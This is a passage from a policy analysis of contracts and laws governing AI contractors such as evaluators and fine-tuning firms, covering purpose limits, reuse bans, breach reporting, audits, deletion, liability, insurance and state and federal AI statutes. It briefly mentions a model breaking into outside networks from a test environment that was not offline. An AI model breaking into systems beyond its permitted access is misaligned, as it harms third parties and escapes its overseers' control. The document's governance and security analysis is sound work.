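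When two parties share responsibility for a control, each may leave it to the other. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked that Irregular's test environment was offline. A safer contract divides a shared control into tasks for each party. For a sealed test network, the firm could agree to try to reach an outside address before each set of runs and send A the result. A would block outgoing traffic at its own end and keep the model switched off until the result arrived.

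### Purpose, reuse and subcontractors

A permitted-purpose clause states which models a contractor may use, for which tasks and until what date. It covers misuse like the reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. The developer can enforce most of the clause on its own servers by limiting each account to the named models. Suing is a poor substitute, because the developer would have to put a monetary value on the harm done by a few people using the model to build websites. But the clause gives the developer clear grounds to close all of a contractor's accounts after one misuse. Anthropic's cyber programme already restricts its members to permitted purposes.

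A ban on reuse stops the firm from selling developer B what A paid for, or from training a model on A's answers. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, published such a ban on September 28, 2026, in a clause for contracts that supply large language models. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the supplier can't use government data to train, fine-tune or improve models for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it. The government owns its data and the supplier keeps its underlying models, but the supplier can't freely distribute a version made only for the government. Similarly, Bank P could control its complaints and its adapter, while the fictional firm keeps its training methods.

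A client will struggle to detect reuse, because nobody can tell from a finished model where each training example came from. Musk admitted that xAI trained on output from OpenAI's models despite OpenAI's terms. A contract can help by requiring the firm to record the source of every training file. It can also set a reasonable sum for the firm to pay for each breach, so that the client doesn't have to prove how much it lost.

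Hurel and colleagues also suggest "IP non-compete clauses" but don't give their wording. A clause that bars the firm from using A's secrets in its work for B is fair, but one that bars it from working for B at all would cost it a fifth of its revenue. If B wanted the same promise, the firm would have to stop working for one of them.

A flow-down clause makes a contractor put the same duties into its subcontractors' contracts. Without one, the firm could promise to delete A's transcripts while a freelancer kept a copy. GSA's clause extends to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the AI. The supplier has to check that these subcontractors can protect the data, but may rely on their attestations and existing certificates. A client usually can't sue under a subcontract it didn't sign, so A should make the firm answerable for its subcontractors'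 mistakes and keep the right to reject any subcontractor.

PSC (2026), a trade group for US government contractors, objected that the flow-down duties in an earlier draft of the clause were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. PSC represents companies that would bear the cost, but its objection is reasonable. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no dealings with the firm that later tunes it, and so no reason to sign that firm's contract. GSA later dropped the draft's separate duties for each role in the supply chain and tied the subcontractor rules to an existing government framework for AI risk (Legal 500, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

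### Breach reports and warnings to other clients

A reporting deadline keeps a contractor from hiding a breach while it investigates or hopes no harm results. GSA's suppliers must report an incident that affects government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until they resolve it, and preserve the evidence for 90 days.

Deadlines add up along a chain of companies. If a subcontractor has 72 hours to tell the firm and the firm has another 72 to tell A, A may not learn of a theft until six days after the subcontractor discovers it. Allowing the subcontractor 24 hours and the firm 48 brings the total back to three days. The contract should also count the time from when someone reasonably suspects a breach, because a firm could otherwise delay its report by putting off confirmation. A can check whether a report is late by comparing it with A's own server logs, and can suspend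 the firm's access if it is.

Clients need a deadline too. Anthropic took four days to tell Irregular about the open connection, so it would have missed a 72-hour deadline.

The firm also needs permission to warn its other clients. Otherwise A could argue that a warning to B broke the firm's promise of confidentiality. A short clause would be enough:

> The firm may tell its other clients about a fault in its own systems without asking us first. It must leave out our name, our models and our results. It must send the notice within 24 hours of finding the fault, to every client that used the affected system.

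B should have the same clause in its contract, plus a right to receive such warnings, so that it can hold the firm responsible if it doesn't get one. Even with both clauses, it would be unclear whether rival developers may act together on a warning. If A and B agreed to delay their next models, a competition authority might suspect collusion. Latta (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the US Congress exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith, or coordinate delays to reduce them. A joint pause might need such an exemption, though a notice about the firm's own network probably doesn't.

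### Audits, changes of ownership and deletion

Audit rights help a client find breaches that the contractor has missed or concealed. The client can enforce these rights by treating a refused audit as a breach and suspending access. A contractor with rival clients can give the rights to an auditor that its clients share. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the Pentagon has had a similar rule in force since September 8 for AI services that its teams use to write proprietary software. The services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models.

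A right to end the contract after a change of ownership protects a client when a rival buys its contractor. It is the easiest clause to enforce, because the client only has to stop supplying the model or the data. OpenAI had such a right in its contract with Cursor. A client should also ask for notice before a sale closes. The contract should define a change of ownership by who has power over the company, so that the clause covers a stake like Meta's in Scale AI.

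Ending the contract doesn't recover what the contractor already has, so the contract also needs a deletion clause. GSA's clause requires the supplier to delete the government's data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes, caches and backups, and to document the deletion. A private client could withhold the last tenth of the fee until an auditor has searched the firm's disks.

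A deletion clause has to let the firm keep some records after a project ends, because wiping everything would destroy logs that somebody might need to investigate a break-in. The contract should list which records the firm keeps, who can access them and when the firm must delete them. The parties also need to agree on deletion before work starts. Legal 500 warns that leaving it until the end can make deletion costly or technically impossible.

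### Liability and insurance clauses

A liability clause determines how much a contractor pays after a breach. The fictional firm earns $4 million a year, a fifth of it from A. Suppose A's contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, or $800,000. If the firm loses a file and the loss costs A $20 million, A bears $19.2 million of that. A could refuse a cap, but if the firm has only $1 million in the bank, A still won't recover the full $20 million.

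An insurance clause requires the firm to carry a minimum amount of coverage. The AI developer can ask for proof of insurance before it opens any accounts for the firm, and can close them if the policy lapses. The developer should also check the exclusions, because a policy written for an ordinary software company may not cover damage from a model that breaks into third-party networks during a test.

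Contractors also need some protection. Hurel and colleagues list liability waivers for good-faith research. Without them, an evaluator might hesitate to report a dangerous capability it found by going slightly beyond its instructions. GSA's June draft capped what a supplier could owe for decommissioning a system and required the government to give the supplier notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That chance is reasonable after a late report but dangerous while a thief is using a stolen login, so the client should be able to suspend access at once and argue about the contract later.

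The US government can also enforce a contractor's promises through the False Claims Act, which lets it sue companies that make false statements to get paid. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that suppliers could face such claims for exaggerating a model's accuracy or hiding its known limits. A firm might face a similar claim if it told a US agency that it had deleted the agency's data but had never searched its backups.

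### What the law requires of contractors

| Rule | Who has duties | How it reaches a contractor | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Through the developer | The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Through the developer | Since January 1, 2026 |
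| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Through the developer | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Through the developer and its yearly audit | From January 1, 2027, with the safety framework and audit a year later |
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Companies with their own Defense Department agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI | Directly, if it has such an agreement | No date yet, because the department first has to write the contract rules |
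| GSA's clause | Suppliers of language models to GSA | Directly as a supplier, or by flow-down as a subcontractor | New solicitations since October 19, 2026 |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The fictional firm is far too small for the main duties to apply to it.

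A fine-tuning firm could conceivably count as a developer, though. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts the computing used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a court counted the original training against whoever tunes the model afterwards, even a small adapter could make the firm a frontier developer. The more natural reading is that a developer can't avoid the law by splitting its own training into stages. Even on the first reading, the firm's low revenue would exempt it from the audit, but it would have to report serious incidents. EU guidance uses the rule of thumb that a company becomes responsible for a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original computing, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

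Illinois law will affect contractors mainly through the independent audit it requires of large developers each year. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for making employees and contractors follow them, so developers will want records from their contractors. The auditor is also a contractor, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on site, but it can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

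Illinois developers have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A can therefore lend the fictional firm a reduced-safeguard model without telling the public. That is sensible for a two-week test, but it may leave nobody outside the two companies aware that the firm has the model.

Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to Levi and colleagues. But in Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The unauthorised use of Mythos and the break-ins from Irregular's test environment would probably not have qualified, since no one reported any injuries. A contractor shouldn't copy that definition into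 its own reporting clause.

Companies that a model has broken into get little help from these laws. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits. California lets some of a developer's own safety staff sue over retaliation. Under the Illinois act, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The higher penalty is at most 0.6 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

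The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary. Developers that sign it commit to protecting their models against outside attackers and insiders, so a careful signatory will impose security terms on anyone with an account. Under the code, they should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice. An evaluator that gets three days with a model has no clear standard to hold the developer to.

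*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, could eventually bind contractors more tightly. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework that covers insiders, tampering, poisoned data and theft, with the toughest requirements close to those for national security systems. The department must then add the framework to its contract rules. A firm that tuned a model for the Pentagon under its own agreement would have to comply. An evaluator that only sends queries to a model on A's servers might not, because testing isn't on the list of covered activities. A subcontractor without its own agreement with the department also falls outside the definition, although the contract rules may extend to it.

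Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a progress report, due in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. The department doesn't appear to have published a finished version. Provisions that depend on new contract rules can take two to four years or longer to have any effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. A developer may replace its models several times in that period.

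Under Section 1513, the department must extend its existing cybersecurity certification scheme where feasible, and that scheme already covers subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) describes the scheme's three levels. At the lowest, companies that handle only basic contract information assess themselves every year. At the highest, the department assesses companies with the most valuable unclassified information every three years.

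### Harm that a small firm cannot pay for

None of these rules ensures that a contractor can pay for the damage it causes. Prosecutors sought $35 million from Peter Williams for stealing Trenchant's exploits, an amount equal to almost nine years of the fictional firm's revenue. A firm that would go bankrupt long before it paid for a disaster also has too little financial reason to prevent one.

Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error that does $50 million of harm. A monitoring system costing $150,000 a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year (0.5 per cent × $50 million), so it is worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than its $1 million, so the system saves its owners an average of only $5,000 a year (0.5 per cent × $1 million). They would also lose future business after a disaster, which gives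 them some further reason to be careful, but perhaps not enough.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. The average yearly cost of the risk is $500,000 without the monitoring and $250,000 with it. If the insurer charged those amounts, the firm would save $100,000 a year by buying the system, and victims could collect from the insurer. But these amounts depend on the 1 per cent figure, which is invented. Insurers have very few AI accidents to learn from, so they may charge several times the true cost or exclude the worst cases. They also can't easily spread the risk when many firms use the same software, because malware in a tool like LiteLLM could lead to claims from dozens of them in one week. Even the $500,000 premium would take an eighth of the firm's revenue.

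Licensing would prevent some harm by keeping careless firms away from dangerous models. A licensing authority could also look at all of a firm's clients together, which no single client can do. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft in Congress, would license the independent bodies that audit frontier developers. A similar licence could cover contractors that hold weights or reduced-safeguard models. But a licence does not compensate victims, and the inspection behind it can go out of date as quickly as any audit.

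The third option is to make a developer pay when a contractor causes harm with access the developer granted. A developer has far more money than most of its contractors, chooses which of them to trust and can close their accounts. If A had to compensate a company that its model broke into from the fictional firm's network, A would have a strong reason to check that network first. The victim wouldn't have to work out which of them had chosen the wrong setting.

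Developer liability could make contractors careless if the developer always paid. The developer should therefore be able to recover part of the money from the firm, up to the limit of the firm's insurance. A more serious problem is that developers might reduce outside testing. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often commission outside assessments without any legal duty, and a developer could avoid the new liability by cancelling them. A law that made developers liable would probably have to require some outside testing too. Such a law would also not help with open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw access. For those models, the firm or its client would have to carry the insurance.

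For closed models that stay on the developer's servers, making the developer liable and requiring the contractor to carry modest insurance looks better than either of the other two options alone. Most of the cost then falls on the company that can control access and afford to pay.

### The risk of leaving only a few large contractors

All these duties have fixed costs, which burden small firms most. If insurance, audits and paperwork cost $400,000 a year, they take 10 per cent of the fictional firm's revenue but only 0.4 per cent of a $100 million company's. Small firms might leave the business or sell themselves to larger ones. Developers would then have fewer contractors to choose from, and one contractor's error would affect more developers.

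Contractors and their lawyers have raised this objection to several government rules. PSC told GSA that the agency's draft could burden some companies disproportionately. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that broad wording in new Pentagon guidance could deter smaller companies from competing for defence work. That guidance concerns political bias in AI models, not security, but its terms can extend to subcontractors. Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, observes that companies that invested early in meeting previous defence security rules gained a competitive edge, and expects something similar for AI. These are mostly predictions, and some come from people with clients or members to defend. Nobody has counted the AI contractors that left the market because of such rules.

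Lawmakers can reduce the burden by tying duties to what a contractor holds. Section 1513 already says security requirements should be narrowly tailored to the technology and the task. Under that approach, a firm that labels data could assess itself once a year, while one that stores weights would need an outside inspection and a large insurance policy. The fictional firm would fall in between as long as A kept the model on its own servers. A could also buy a single policy for all its contractors, so a firm with 12 employees wouldn't have to find an insurer willing to cover it alone.
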